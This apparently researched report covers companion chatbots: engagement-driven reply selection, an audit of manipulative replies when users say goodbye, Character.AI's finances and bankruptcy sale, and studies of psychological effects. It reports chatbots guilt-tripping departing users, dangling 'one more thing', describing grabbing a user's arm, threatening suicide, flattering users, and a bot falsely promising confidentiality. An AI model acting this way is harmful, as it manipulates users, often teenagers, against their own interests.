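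Suppose Captain Wren runs on a system like this. Ada tells him she has school tomorrow and is going to bed. The language model drafts four replies, and the reward model estimates the chance that she will answer each one. The percentages are invented.

| Wren's draft | Chance that Ada answers |
|---|---|
| Wishes her goodnight and promises to keep the lamp lit | 6% |
| Says goodnight and warns her about the wet step | 9% |
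| Grumbles that she has only just wiped her boots | 35% |
| Says that before she goes, he must tell her what he saw in the fog | 60% |

The software sends the fourth draft, chosen using a score that doesn't account for Ada's sleep. Ada asks what Wren saw, ten minutes past her bedtime. Nobody at the company wrote the message or decided that Wren should cling to visitors, and the girl who created him asked only for a gruff man who likes puns.

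The training data has the same bias. In Chai's simplest scheme, a reply counted as engaging if the user answered it, so the last reply in every conversation counted as a failure. That included nearly every good goodbye, because a good goodbye is nearly always the last reply. Wren's goodbye would count as a failure even if Ada closed the app happy and slept well.

Choosing among several drafts also makes a rare habit more common. If one in ten of the language model's bedtime drafts contains a hook, picking a draft at random sends a hook 10% of the time. If the reward model always scores hooks highest, the software sends one whenever any of the four drafts contains it, which happens 34% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴). With 16 drafts, it would be 81%. Irvine and colleagues tried 16, which lengthened conversations by about another 14%, but they kept to four because extra drafts cost money and slow replies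 drove users away.

Companies have published a little more since then. Chai's *Blending Is All You Need* (2024) compared chat models by user retention and average time spent per visiting user. Meta has disclosed more. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues trained versions of the company's general assistant, Meta AI, to earn heart-shaped "love" reactions. The version trained with the most weight on these reactions received 28% more of them. Its tone became more positive and bubbly, but its helpfulness and safety scores fell.

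Training on hearts is linked fairly directly to sycophancy, because people seldom put a heart on a refusal, and the reward model therefore sometimes gave lower scores to correct refusals. Users who gave a larger share of hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week, but this correlation may exist because people who already liked the assistant did both. When the researchers pushed the training too far, the model began adding "Bye! Sending Love!" to its messages, apparently because users often leave a heart when a conversation ends. If a company rewards further replies instead, its model may learn to discourage users from leaving when they say goodbye.

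Nie and colleagues say they optimised Meta's characters for engagement. They chose training examples using models that predicted whether the user would continue within ten minutes and whether they would give a thumbs-up. The main reward came from trained annotators, who compared how engaging replies were. Seven of the eight models released between July 2024 and April 2025 raised engagement in week-long tests, and the best raised engagement depth by 19.4%.

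The characters also became better written, at least by one measure: the share of instructions they followed rose from 59.2% to 84.8% during the project. Annotators also checked for repetitive phrases and needless refusals. Users have good reasons to find a character who stays in the story more engaging, so the rise in engagement can't by itself show that the models became more manipulative. Nie and colleagues call the development of such chatbots "largely opaque". The Chai and Meta papers prove that chatbots are trained for engagement, but they can't show how Character.AI, Talkie or PolyBuzz chose their replies.

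### What characters do when users say goodbye

The best evidence on replies meant to keep users from leaving comes from outside the companies. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots at all. In three sets of conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% contained a farewell, and the share rose above half among some of the longest conversations. People who say goodbye are therefore often the most involved users, and they tell the software when they mean to leave.

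The researchers then audited PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI and Chai, plus Flourish, a wellness app, for contrast. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, played the user, exchanging four messages with a character before sending a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now." The researchers collected 200 replies from each app, and two people judged whether each reply was manipulative.

| App | Manipulative replies to a farewell |
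|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

On average, the five commercial companion apps gave manipulative replies to 37.4% of farewells. About a third of these replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, which many human friends would also say. Others claimed that the character would suffer, demanded an answer, hinted at something the user would miss, or ignored the farewell. About one in eight described physical restraint, such as the character grabbing the user's arm.

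Some of the manipulative farewells on role-play platforms are fiction. The researchers picked popular characters at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, and a character written as a possessive vampire should resist a goodbye. Such behavior can still do harm when it is in character. One woman in Chen and Hiniker's study had chosen a Character.AI character without knowing that he came from a book in which he was mentally ill. When she tried to break up with him, he threatened to kill himself. She knew he wasn't real, but the threat frightened her enough that she was wary of trying another AI relationship. Fiction also can't explain the result for Replika, which is sold as a supportive companion but produced manipulative farewells nearly a third of the time.

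Chai had the lowest share of the five, although it had published a method for rewarding continued conversation, so engagement training alone does not easily explain the ranking. Chai may have changed its system by 2025, or its characters may have produced few hooks for a reward model to select. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the replies came from training, developers' instructions or unintended habits. Flourish shows that a companion can let users leave, though it has a different purpose and, unlike the others, offered no paid extras at the time.

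An experiment with 1,161 American adults tested whether the tactics work. Each participant talked for 15 minutes with a chatbot called Jessie and then sent a farewell. Jessie answered with either a kind goodbye or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit, assigned at random. Participants could then leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

All five tactics kept people longer, and a promise of "one more thing" had the strongest effect. People who received it sent an average of 3.6 further messages and stayed for 98 seconds, compared with 0.23 messages and 16 seconds after the kind goodbye. The paper's headline claim of up to 14 times more messages comes from this comparison, which makes the effect sound larger than it is because hardly anyone answers a kind goodbye. The experiment also did not include a friendly reply that simply invited an answer, such as asking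 what Ada has at school tomorrow, so part of the effect may come from leaving the conversation open.

Curiosity explained much of the effect of "one more thing", and anger explained some of the extra messages after the other tactics. Enjoyment explained neither effect. The researchers also read 250 conversations that had continued, and in three-quarters of them people repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were polite. After a chatbot described grabbing one person by the arm, that person suggested meeting again after eight in the evening. In a second experiment, the curiosity hook worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15, so it does not depend on a long relationship.

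Users might quit an app over these tactics, but probably only over the crude ones. Another 1,137 adults read one of the exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. On a 100-point scale, the average was 74 for physical restraint, 46 for a neutral goodbye and 43 for "one more thing", so the tactic that held people longest did not appear to make them more likely to quit. In *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), De Freitas says that people are not very good at detecting this kind of manipulation, though they did rate "one more thing" as more manipulative than the neutral goodbye. A later summary, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2026), adds that curiosity holds people less when they see an intent to manipulate, so teaching teenagers to recognise the tactic might help a little.

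None of these experiments included adolescents. De Freitas and colleagues suspect that they are more vulnerable, which is plausible but untested.

### The case that users stay because they enjoy it

People may instead talk to characters for hours because it is fun. Blake and colleagues found teenagers using Character.AI alongside Wattpad, a site for publishing stories, and taking ideas from one to the other. Some said that role-play had improved their writing. One minor described spending "all night" on the two sites. Staying up that late is worrying, but some children have always done the same to read novels.

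The farewell experiment doesn't refute this explanation, because it measured what happened after people had decided to leave. The strongest hook added 82 seconds, so one a day would account for less than 2% of the 75 minutes that Character.AI has reported as average daily use. Repeated hooks could add more, and a user who stays because of one may keep chatting for another hour. But farewell hooks alone seem unlikely to produce heavy use.

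Chai's own results also give this view some support. In a 30-day test, Irvine and colleagues compared a chatbot with no reward model to versions of it that each used a reward model trained to predict something different.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
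| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Choosing replies that people were content to keep barely lengthened conversations, but it raised retention twice as much as choosing replies that people would answer. The qualities that prolong a conversation seem to differ partly from those that bring people back. The comparison between the last two rows matters most to a company deciding whether to stop rewarding continuation. Retention differs by 5.6 percentage points, but each figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points either way, so the loss might be small or even zero. Conversations would get shorter, though, which matters to a company that sells advertising.

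This was one test of a weak chatbot in 2023, when many replies were bad enough to need replacing. A user may also keep a reply because it flatters her. The woman whose companion praised her for giving up would have had no reason to press the button for a new reply, and a finding that users were satisfied doesn't distinguish her from a teenager who liked a plot twist. Of the ways these products keep users talking, sycophancy is the hardest to classify, because people enjoy it even when it may be bad for them.

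### What would separate the two explanations

Company records probably already show some of what keeps users talking. A platform that scores several drafts of each reply could count how often its software rejected a plain goodbye in favor of a message that would prolong the chat. It could also measure what share of sessions begin with a notification, and what share of chat time comes after users first say they have to go. If those shares are small, users stay mostly because of the conversation itself. Character.AI's records from before November 2025 would be especially useful because they cover minors' open-ended chats.

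An experiment would be better. A platform could randomly give half its users a version with plain goodbyes, no messages from absent characters and no daily rewards, but the same characters, memory and quality of writing. If daily use fell from 60 minutes to 55 and just as many users remained after a month, the removed features would have contributed little, and dropping them would cost the company little. If use fell to 30 minutes, those features would account for half of daily use.

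Even if removing these features greatly reduced the time people spent chatting, that wouldn't prove they hadn't wanted to spend it, since a notification can remind someone of a story she meant to finish. The platform could therefore offer the features back after a month, with a plain description of each. If most users declined, that would be good evidence that the features had kept them talking longer than they wanted. Researchers would also need to ask about sleep and regret, because people can later wish they had chosen differently. A trial that removes features would be easier to justify with minors than one that adds them, because it only reduces the pressure to keep talking.

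Researchers would need to test warmth and memory separately, and would first have to agree on what counts as a hook. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), an evaluation of AI assistants, uses a language model to search replies for cliffhangers, attempts to make users feel guilty about being away, and phrases such as "I'm always here for you". Its instructions include a special case for users who explicitly asked for a chatty friend or companion, which describes nearly everyone on a companion app.

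## Competition, running costs and the price of protecting minors

Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors in November 2025 and filed for bankruptcy less than a year later. Its chief executive told the court under oath that the company was spending far more on computing power than it earned well before it turned any minors away. The bankruptcy is therefore weak evidence that a company in this market cannot protect minors and survive.

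### From a $1 billion valuation to an auction

In 2023 investors led by the venture capital firm a16z put $150 million into Character.AI at a $1 billion valuation (Koebler, 2026, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*). In August 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to license its technology, and the two founders left to work at Google. Little of that money can have stayed in the business, since a tenth of it would have paid for more than two years of compute at the 2025 rate. According to *character ai*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra, the remaining staff stopped building language models from scratch and adapted openly available ones from Meta, DeepSeek and others.

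A year later Character.AI was looking for a buyer or new investors. PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs* put its revenue at about $30 million a year, mostly from a $9.99 monthly subscription that added features such as voice calls. The company introduced advertising in the app in mid-2025, then limited and later ended open-ended chat for under-18s, and added in-app purchases in early 2026.

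In 2025, Disney demanded that Character.AI stop using Disney characters without permission. The two companies later signed a services agreement, which the *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) dates to September 18, 2026. Disney also hired Character.AI's chief executive before the bankruptcy filing. *Character.AI破产启示录* (杨, 2026), a Chinese business article, reports that about 65 other employees went with him, leaving a little over 20, and that none of 28 possible buyers wanted the whole company.

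On October 12, 2026, the company filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, a US procedure that lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or is sold. It told users in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it would close the platform if no buyer came forward to run it.

Press reports give different prices for the sale because the bid rose and there are two deals. In November a newly formed company, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, made an opening bid of $10 million in cash, which set a minimum for the auction. On December 2 Character.AI named it the winner with a bid of over $32 million "in cash and other valuable consideration", in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million,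 which leaves more than $7 million in other forms of payment. Disney is separately paying $20 million for a non-exclusive licence to some of the technology, which does not include the app or the users' chats.

The two deals would bring in $44.7 million in cash, less than the debts of more than $50 million reported in Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Both deals need approval from the bankruptcy judge, Brendan Shannon, whose hearing is on December 7 and 8. The company expects to complete them around December 31.

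### What each user cost

The most detailed figures for Character.ai come from a sworn declaration by Colin Adams, who took over as chief executive and also works for the firm advising the company on its bankruptcy. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) cites the declaration in reporting that revenue reached $5.3 million in August 2026, with $2.8 million from subscriptions and $2.5 million from advertising. Those two amounts add up to the total, so in-app purchases either earned very little or are included in one of them. The company was still losing $8–9 million a month.

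Compute was the largest expense. It cost $13.8 million a month in 2024, $10 million a month in 2025 and $56.1 million in total over the first eight months of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which takes the figures from Koebler's reporting on the declaration. The 2026 figure averages $7.0 million a month.

Comparing the 2025 compute bill with peak revenue is misleading, because revenue peaked in August 2026, when compute cost less. Dividing both by 20 million monthly users, the number in most press reports, gives about $0.50 of compute and $0.27 of revenue per user, but Adams told the court that there were about 12 million monthly users.

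| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly users | 20 million (February) | 12 million (declaration) |
| Compute per month | $10.0 million | $7.0 million (January–August average) |
| Revenue per month | About $2.5 million (summer) | $5.3 million (August) |
| Compute per user | $0.50 | $0.58 |
| Revenue per user | $0.13 | $0.44 |

In 2026, compute cost about $58 per hundred monthly users, while advertising brought in $21 and subscriptions $23. At $9.99 each, the subscription revenue came from two or three people, whose fees subsidized the other users. If the true number of users was still 20 million, compute costs and revenue per user would both be lower, but compute costs would still exceed revenue by about a third.

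Sacra's *Character.AI unit economics mismatch* reports that Character.AI's engineers halved the cost of generating text in January 2026, when the service was handling more than a billion queries a day. If each query produces one reply, the 2026 compute bill at that volume comes to about a fiftieth of a cent per reply. If Ada exchanged 100 messages with Captain Wren every evening, she would cost the company about 70 cents a month. That is very little to spend on a subscriber, but more than the average user brought in.

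How a company earns money therefore affects what it gains from long conversations. A subscriber pays the same for ten minutes a day as for three hours, so once she chats enough to be likely to renew, further use only adds to the company's costs. Advertising lets the company earn money from the extra time, because a longer session has room for more ads. Character.AI moved towards advertising in the year before its bankruptcy, and by August 2026 almost half its revenue depended on it. According to Adams, users were spending an average of about 120 minutes a day on the service, though he did not say whether this was before or after the company excluded minors.

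### Why Character.AI failed

In 2026 the company spent an average of $7.0 million a month on compute and $2.5 million a month on salaries and benefits. Together these exceeded its best month's revenue by $4.2 million. Koebler reports that the company described the business as unsustainable even without its legal problems.

The direct cost of the lawsuits and investigations is harder to determine. Revenue of $5.3 million and a loss of $8–9 million imply total costs of about $14 million in August. Subtracting average spending on compute and staff leaves $4–5 million for everything else, including marketing, rent and lawyers. Even if all of it had gone to lawyers, the company would still have lost about $4 million a month without any legal costs.

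But legal trouble can do more damage than the legal bills alone, because many AI companies lose money and need new investment to survive. Rijo reports that lawsuits and regulators drove investors away from Character.AI, and in another court filing the company listed "potential litigation related liabilities" among the reasons it could not support itself. Running costs explain why the company needed new money, and legal risk is probably part of why nobody provided it. The founders' departure in 2024 can't have helped either. Adams had a reason to mention lawsuits and regulators, since they make the failure look less like management's fault, but it is easy to believe that investors worried about a company that families were suing over their children's deaths.

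Much of the loss of users came well before the under-18 ban, although the ban is the cause most often given. Roborhythms, a blog that is not a strong source, reports that monthly users fell from a peak of around 28 million in mid-2024 to 20 million in early 2025. It blames product changes that annoyed the most committed users. The company was replacing its own models with cheaper ones in this period, so cutting costs may have driven some people away.

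The ban could have contributed to the later fall from 20 million to 12 million. Adams did not say when the company counted the 12 million, and the two figures may not use the same definition of a user. Minors also seem too few to account for the whole fall. The News International reports that more than two million of roughly 21 million American accounts belonged to minors, or about a tenth, while monthly users fell by 40%. Counting children who gave a false age would raise the minors' share, possibly by a lot, and minors may have used their accounts more than adults did.

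Revenue also roughly doubled between the summer of 2025 and August 2026, a period that includes the ban on minors chatting. The ban may have slowed growth, but it did not make revenue collapse.

### How rivals pay for the same conversations

Other companies cover the cost in different ways. Replika has far fewer users than Character.AI but earns more from each, because it relies more on subscriptions, according to Sacra's comparison. Chai instead made its replies cheap to generate. It reached about $40 million a year in revenue with more than 10 million users, partly by using small models of its own. If those are monthly users, Chai earned about $0.33 per user per month, less than Character.AI did in August 2026, so any advantage must come from lower costs. Sacra's *CHAI's Inference Infrastructure Advantage* reports that Chai runs thousands of chips in four regions and stores its models in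 a compressed form that needs less computing power. Neither account gives Chai's profit or loss, so it isn't clear that the approach is profitable.

Wrtn, a South Korean company that sells interactive stories, shows that people will pay for role-play. According to Sacra, its storytelling service OOC was earning $7.2 million a month by August 2026, more than Character.AI ever did. Long story sessions are also expensive to run, so, as with Chai, high revenue doesn't necessarily mean Wrtn is profitable.

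Meta can pay for its characters with advertising revenue from its other services, and may find them worthwhile if they keep people on Instagram or WhatsApp. xAI offers its companions alongside a general assistant. Companies like these don't need a companion to make a profit by itself, which makes it hard for an independent company to raise its prices. Talkie and PolyBuzz, which teenagers can use for free, are the closest substitutes for Character.AI.

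A company's age policy is only weakly related to whether children use its product. Replika and Nomi have age gates, but Steyer found them easy to bypass. Such a gate costs a company almost nothing because few customers leave, and it lets the company say that it does not serve children. When Character.AI barred minors, they already had alternatives: PolyBuzz had reached more of the children in Maheux and colleagues' device logs than Character.AI had.

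### Whether the first company to restrict minors loses

One argument is that competition discourages companies from checking users' ages. Suppose two role-play apps have equally good characters, and one starts checking ages. Its teenage users move to the other app, and some adults follow because they don't want to show an identity document. The second app now has more users, more user-made characters and more conversations to train its model on. So neither company wants to go first, even if the people running both would like minors to be safer.

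Character.AI's average user cost more in compute than they brought in, which complicates the argument. If a tenth of its 12 million users left, and they were average in every way, the company would lose about $0.53 million a month in revenue but save about $0.70 million in compute, leaving it slightly better off. It would gain more if those users were teenagers without credit cards. In practice, the saving would be smaller at first, since a company may have rented its chips for months ahead and some of its compute goes on training. Either way, the effect would be small compared with a loss of $8–9 million a month.

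Checking ages need not be ruinous either. At an illustrative $0.50 per person, checking all 12 million users would cost $6 million. That is more than the company's revenue in its best month, but less than it was losing each month.

Protecting minors probably makes it harder for a company to compete mostly by slowing its growth. A start-up that loses money on each user needs investors to believe it will one day be large and profitable, and a falling user count makes that harder to believe. A role-play platform that excludes minors also loses the characters they would have made, which adults might have enjoyed too. Losing minors is less of a risk for a company that already earns enough from adult subscribers than for one still trying to grow on advertising.

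The effect of Character.AI's ban depends on how many of the excluded teenagers moved to PolyBuzz or Talkie. If most did, the ban did little for their safety and helped the company's rivals. If most lost interest, restricting first puts a company at less of a disadvantage than the argument implies, because its rivals don't gain the users it loses.

Those who think competition can be made compatible with safety point to pressures that would fall on every company, starting with liability. They see Character.AI's ban on minors as a warning against restricting late. If the company had restricted minors in 2023, it might have avoided some of the claims that later frightened investors. Instead, it imposed the ban after the claims had arisen, so it lost its younger users without removing its past liabilities.

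Liability deters less when the decision-makers have already been paid. Google's deal came two years before the bankruptcy, and Character.ai has asked to sell its assets free of earlier claims. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the contract Smirks and Pangs signed in November also required a court finding that Smirks and Pangs has no liability for users' conversations before the sale. A future founder might conclude that it is safe to grow quickly, sell the technology and leave the claims with whatever remains. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* names the founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas Adiwarsana, as defendants alongside the company. If cases like that succeed, founders will have less reason to think this strategy is safe.

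App stores could act faster than courts. If Apple and Google passed the same age signal to every companion app and removed those that ignored it, no company would lose users to a less careful rival in the same store. A shared signal would also be cheaper than separate checks by each company. But these services also have websites, so a 15-year-old who can't install an app may still be able to open it in a browser.

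A common legal rule would also cover websites, at least those run by companies that the country's courts can reach. It would remove the disadvantage of acting first, since all the companies would have to act on the same day. But Character.AI would still have lost money under a rule that also bound PolyBuzz and Talkie, and a company that expects to run out of cash within months has little reason to spend any of it on moderation or testing. The new owner will face the same problem. At the August rate, the platform would lose as much as the cash part of its purchase price in about three months.

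### Intimate conversations as an asset

A bankrupt company's managers have to raise as much as they can for its creditors, and at a companion company the assets they can sell include users' conversations. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs* that Smirks and Pangs' first bid covered Character.ai's chats, app, models and accounts with advertising networks.

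Character.AI denies that this is a sale to a data buyer, and says the chats are moving so that people can keep using their accounts and characters without interruption. That is a good reason, since Ada would have little cause to stay with the new owner if her chats with Captain Wren were lost in the sale. But the chats have other uses. A company can train models on them, as Chai did, and an advertiser might pay well to know which users are lonely, ill or newly divorced. The sale price doesn't show how much the chats are worth, because it covers everything the buyer is getting.

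The November contract gave users little protection. It required a court order allowing the chats to move "without requiring any further consent of any third parties". In the contract, Character.AI made promises about users' consent, age checks and its dealings with regulators. Those promises lapse when the sale closes, and the buyer accepted no privacy or safety rules for the period afterwards. Character.AI now says the buyer is committed to maintaining its standards. State attorneys general want the court to hold the buyer to the existing privacy commitments, and the judge could still write such duties into the order approving the sale.

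The terms the company announced in December exclude under-18s' accounts and the data attached to them from the sale. This is an improvement for minors whose age the company knows. But a 15-year-old who entered a false birthdate may be recorded as an adult, in which case her chats would go to the buyer. The buyer may also receive what someone confided to a character at 15 if that person has since turned 18 and the exclusion depends on a user's age at the time of the sale.

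Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, also warns that the models may derive from data the company had no right to collect. He wants the court to pause the sale until someone establishes how the company built them. He also quotes a Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist, which told testers that "anything you share here stays just between you and me." A distressed teenager could easily have believed this promise, though no employee wrote it and a language model has no way to keep it.

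If the sale were paused, the company might have to close before an investigation finished, because it loses millions of dollars every month. Users who don't want to wait for the judge can delete their accounts or download their data, but deleting an account does not change a model that the company has already trained on those users' conversations.

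## What surveys and experiments show about psychological effects

The best experiments on companion chatbots have enrolled adults, while the evidence on young people comes almost entirely from surveys and online posts. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026), a research review, calls the evidence on adolescents uneven and notes that much of the work on dependence comes from adult samples. These experiments can show how chatbots affect adults, but not whether a 14-year-old would react the same way. School surveys cover the right age group, but researchers can seldom determine from them whether chatbots cause distress or distressed students seek out chatbots.

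### Trials that assigned people to a chatbot

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 adults aged 18 to 72 either to chat with Replika, a companion chatbot, or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Replika made no significant difference overall to loneliness, relationships or social health, which the researchers measured by asking about belonging and satisfaction with other people. It also did not seem especially hard to give up. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026).

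This result rules out only fairly large effects. With about 90 people in each group, a simple comparison has a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations but would often miss one of 0.2. A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread around the average.

Participants in the trial who wanted company more also tended to see Replika as more humanlike, and those who saw it that way reported a larger impact on their social lives. But the impact measure did not distinguish good effects from bad ones, so a person who thought Replika had badly hurt their friendships got the same score as one who thought it had greatly helped. These findings are also correlations, because the researchers did not randomise how humanlike Replika seemed to each person.

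Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, ran a larger trial at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. They asked 981 adults, with a mean age of 39.9, to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. Everyone used a chatbot, so the trial can compare kinds of use but can't show whether using a chatbot is better than not using one. Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the four weeks, but the researchers note that the season or the holidays could explain both changes.

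The differences between the assigned groups were tiny. People who discussed personal topics ended slightly lonelier than those who talked freely (a coefficient of 0.03, on a scale from 1 to 4), but also slightly less dependent on the chatbot. Voice users were a little less lonely and less dependent than text users. However, the researchers adjusted these comparisons for time spent, which the expressive voice had raised from 4.35 to 6.16 minutes a day. Adjusting for something the treatment changed loses part of the protection against bias that randomisation provides.

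People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the study lonelier, more emotionally dependent and less sociable. This result is more alarming, but it falls outside the randomised comparison because participants chose how long to continue after the first five minutes. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which helps, but a participant whose relationship ended in the second week could have both chatted more and finished lonelier because of the breakup.

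Neither trial provides much evidence about heavy use. The average participant in the ChatGPT trial used it for 5.32 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over four weeks. A user would reach that total in two days at the 75 minutes a day that Character.AI once reported.

### A trial that varied how friendly the AI was

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal calculations of an open language model to raise or lower its warmth, humour, claims of feeling and interest in the user. They randomly assigned 2,028 people, all British adults, to one of five settings for four weeks, with a conversation of five to ten minutes every weekday. They also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the model could draw on earlier chats.

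The table compares people who had the relationship-seeking settings with those who had the colder ones. All but the last two rows are in points on 100-point scales.

| Outcome | Effect of relationship-seeking AI |
|---|---|
| How engaging people found it | +7.4 |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Relying on it between sessions | +2.7 |
| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
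| Wanting AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health after a month | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health after a month | +0.04 standard deviations (not significant) |

The friendlier models increased attachment without making people feel better after a month. They improved mood during a conversation, but that benefit shrank with repetition. They were 11 points more engaging in the first session but only 4 points more engaging in the twentieth, while sadness about the ending grew. Kirk and colleagues compare this to habits that people still want after they have stopped enjoying them much.

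A moderate level of warmth increased attachment the most, and the warmest setting put some people off. Memory of earlier chats made little difference to most outcomes, which is surprising given how much Chen and Hiniker's interviewees valued it. This is possibly because warm models seemed more personalised even without access to earlier chats. A month of five-minute conversations also gives a model much less to remember than a year-long romantic relationship does.

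The researchers classed 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because their sadness at parting rose while their enjoyment fell. About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 given a relationship-seeking model instead of a colder one, or for every 11 when the relationship-seeking model also discussed personal matters. These figures describe trends in a few ratings over four weeks, not rates of addiction, and much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the model.

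The findings on health are more precise than those from the Replika trial. The margin of error for emotional health runs from −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations, so a large average effect is very unlikely for adults at this dose. People who discussed personal matters ended 0.06 standard deviations worse off than those who discussed politics. They may have missed a benefit rather than been harmed, since their emotional health was about the same as that of a separate group who had talked to the model only once. But the researchers did not randomise who joined which group.

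### Trials with people as the alternative

First-year university students are the group closest to teenagers in these trials. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial of 296 first-semester students. For two weeks, each student chatted daily with Sam, a chatbot built to be an ideal supportive friend, texted a randomly chosen fellow student, or wrote one sentence in a journal. Only texting a fellow student reduced loneliness, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Chatting with Sam eased bad moods more than journaling did, but had no more effect on loneliness than journaling.

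Another set of studies had more favourable results. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) found that companions relieved loneliness about as well as interacting with another person. Timing may explain part of the disagreement. In *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, a thesis on the student trial, Li (2025) distinguishes the immediate relief of a brief chat from a change that lasts for weeks. A person could feel better after chatting each evening and still be just as lonely at the end of the month.

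In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 306 people to give up AI for two weeks and compared them with 319 who kept using it. Those who stopped became less lonely (a coefficient of −0.099, with a 2.8% probability of a difference at least that large by chance) and had more social contact. This is the best evidence so far that ordinary chatbot use detracts from people's social lives. However, participants knew which group they were in, and someone who has just given up chatbots for a study about loneliness may try harder to see friends. The trial also covered AI use in general, not just companion apps.

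### Why a link between use and distress can run either way

In the largest study of young people, Kamilla Bonnesen of the University of Ottawa and her colleagues surveyed 39,761 Ontario students in grades 4 to 12. About a fifth had turned to a chatbot for help with feelings or relationships. The university reports that 57.7% of that group scored above a questionnaire's threshold for serious emotional problems, compared with 29.2% of other students. A score above the threshold isn't a diagnosis.

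A gap like that could appear even if chatbots only ever helped. For example, a school might have 1,000 students, 200 of them in serious distress. Half of the distressed students start confiding in a chatbot, and so do 80 of the other 800. The chatbot relieves the distress of ten students and harms nobody. A survey would then find serious distress in 90 of the 180 users (50%) and in 100 of the 820 non-users (12%). A newspaper could accurately report that users were four times as likely to be distressed, even though the chatbot had only helped. The same gap could appear if distress had no influence on who started using the chatbot, but using it made many students distressed.

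The Ontario researchers adjusted for demographics, loneliness, use of AI for schoolwork, and whether students felt they mattered to others. The difference fell from about twice the rate to 26% higher. It isn't obvious that they should have adjusted for loneliness, because doing so removes a misleading part of the link if lonely students seek out chatbots, but removes part of the harm from the estimate if chatbots make students lonely. Medical Dialogues also reports that using AI for schoolwork was linked to emotional problems, and more so with heavier use. Homework help seems an unlikely cause of serious distress, so part of both links probably reflects which students use AI a lot.

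Bonnesen says the results do not mean that AI is causing the struggles, and suggests treating emotional use as a sign that a student needs more support. Judging by the percentages, this sign would miss about two-thirds of the students above the threshold, who had not used AI in this way.

Following the same people over time helps show whether chatbot use leads to loneliness or loneliness leads to chatbot use. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. Using chatbots more for company predicted greater loneliness later on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. The link may therefore run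 both ways, but each direction depends on a different measure, and the researchers describe the analysis as exploratory.

For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. At the second survey, people who were more involved with characters tended to have lower well-being. Involvement at the start did not directly predict later well-being, and its indirect link through continued use was only 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations. The people who returned had been less happy and less intensive users at the start than those who dropped out. The researchers corrected for this, but such corrections depend on assumptions that nobody can fully check.

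Lonely people may respond differently from the average user. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with small social networks who sought emotional support from companions. But *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large Japanese study in which companion use was associated with higher well-being, most strongly among very lonely adults. Both findings are correlations, so they leave open whether the loneliest users gain or lose the most from companions.

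### What young people prefer and describe

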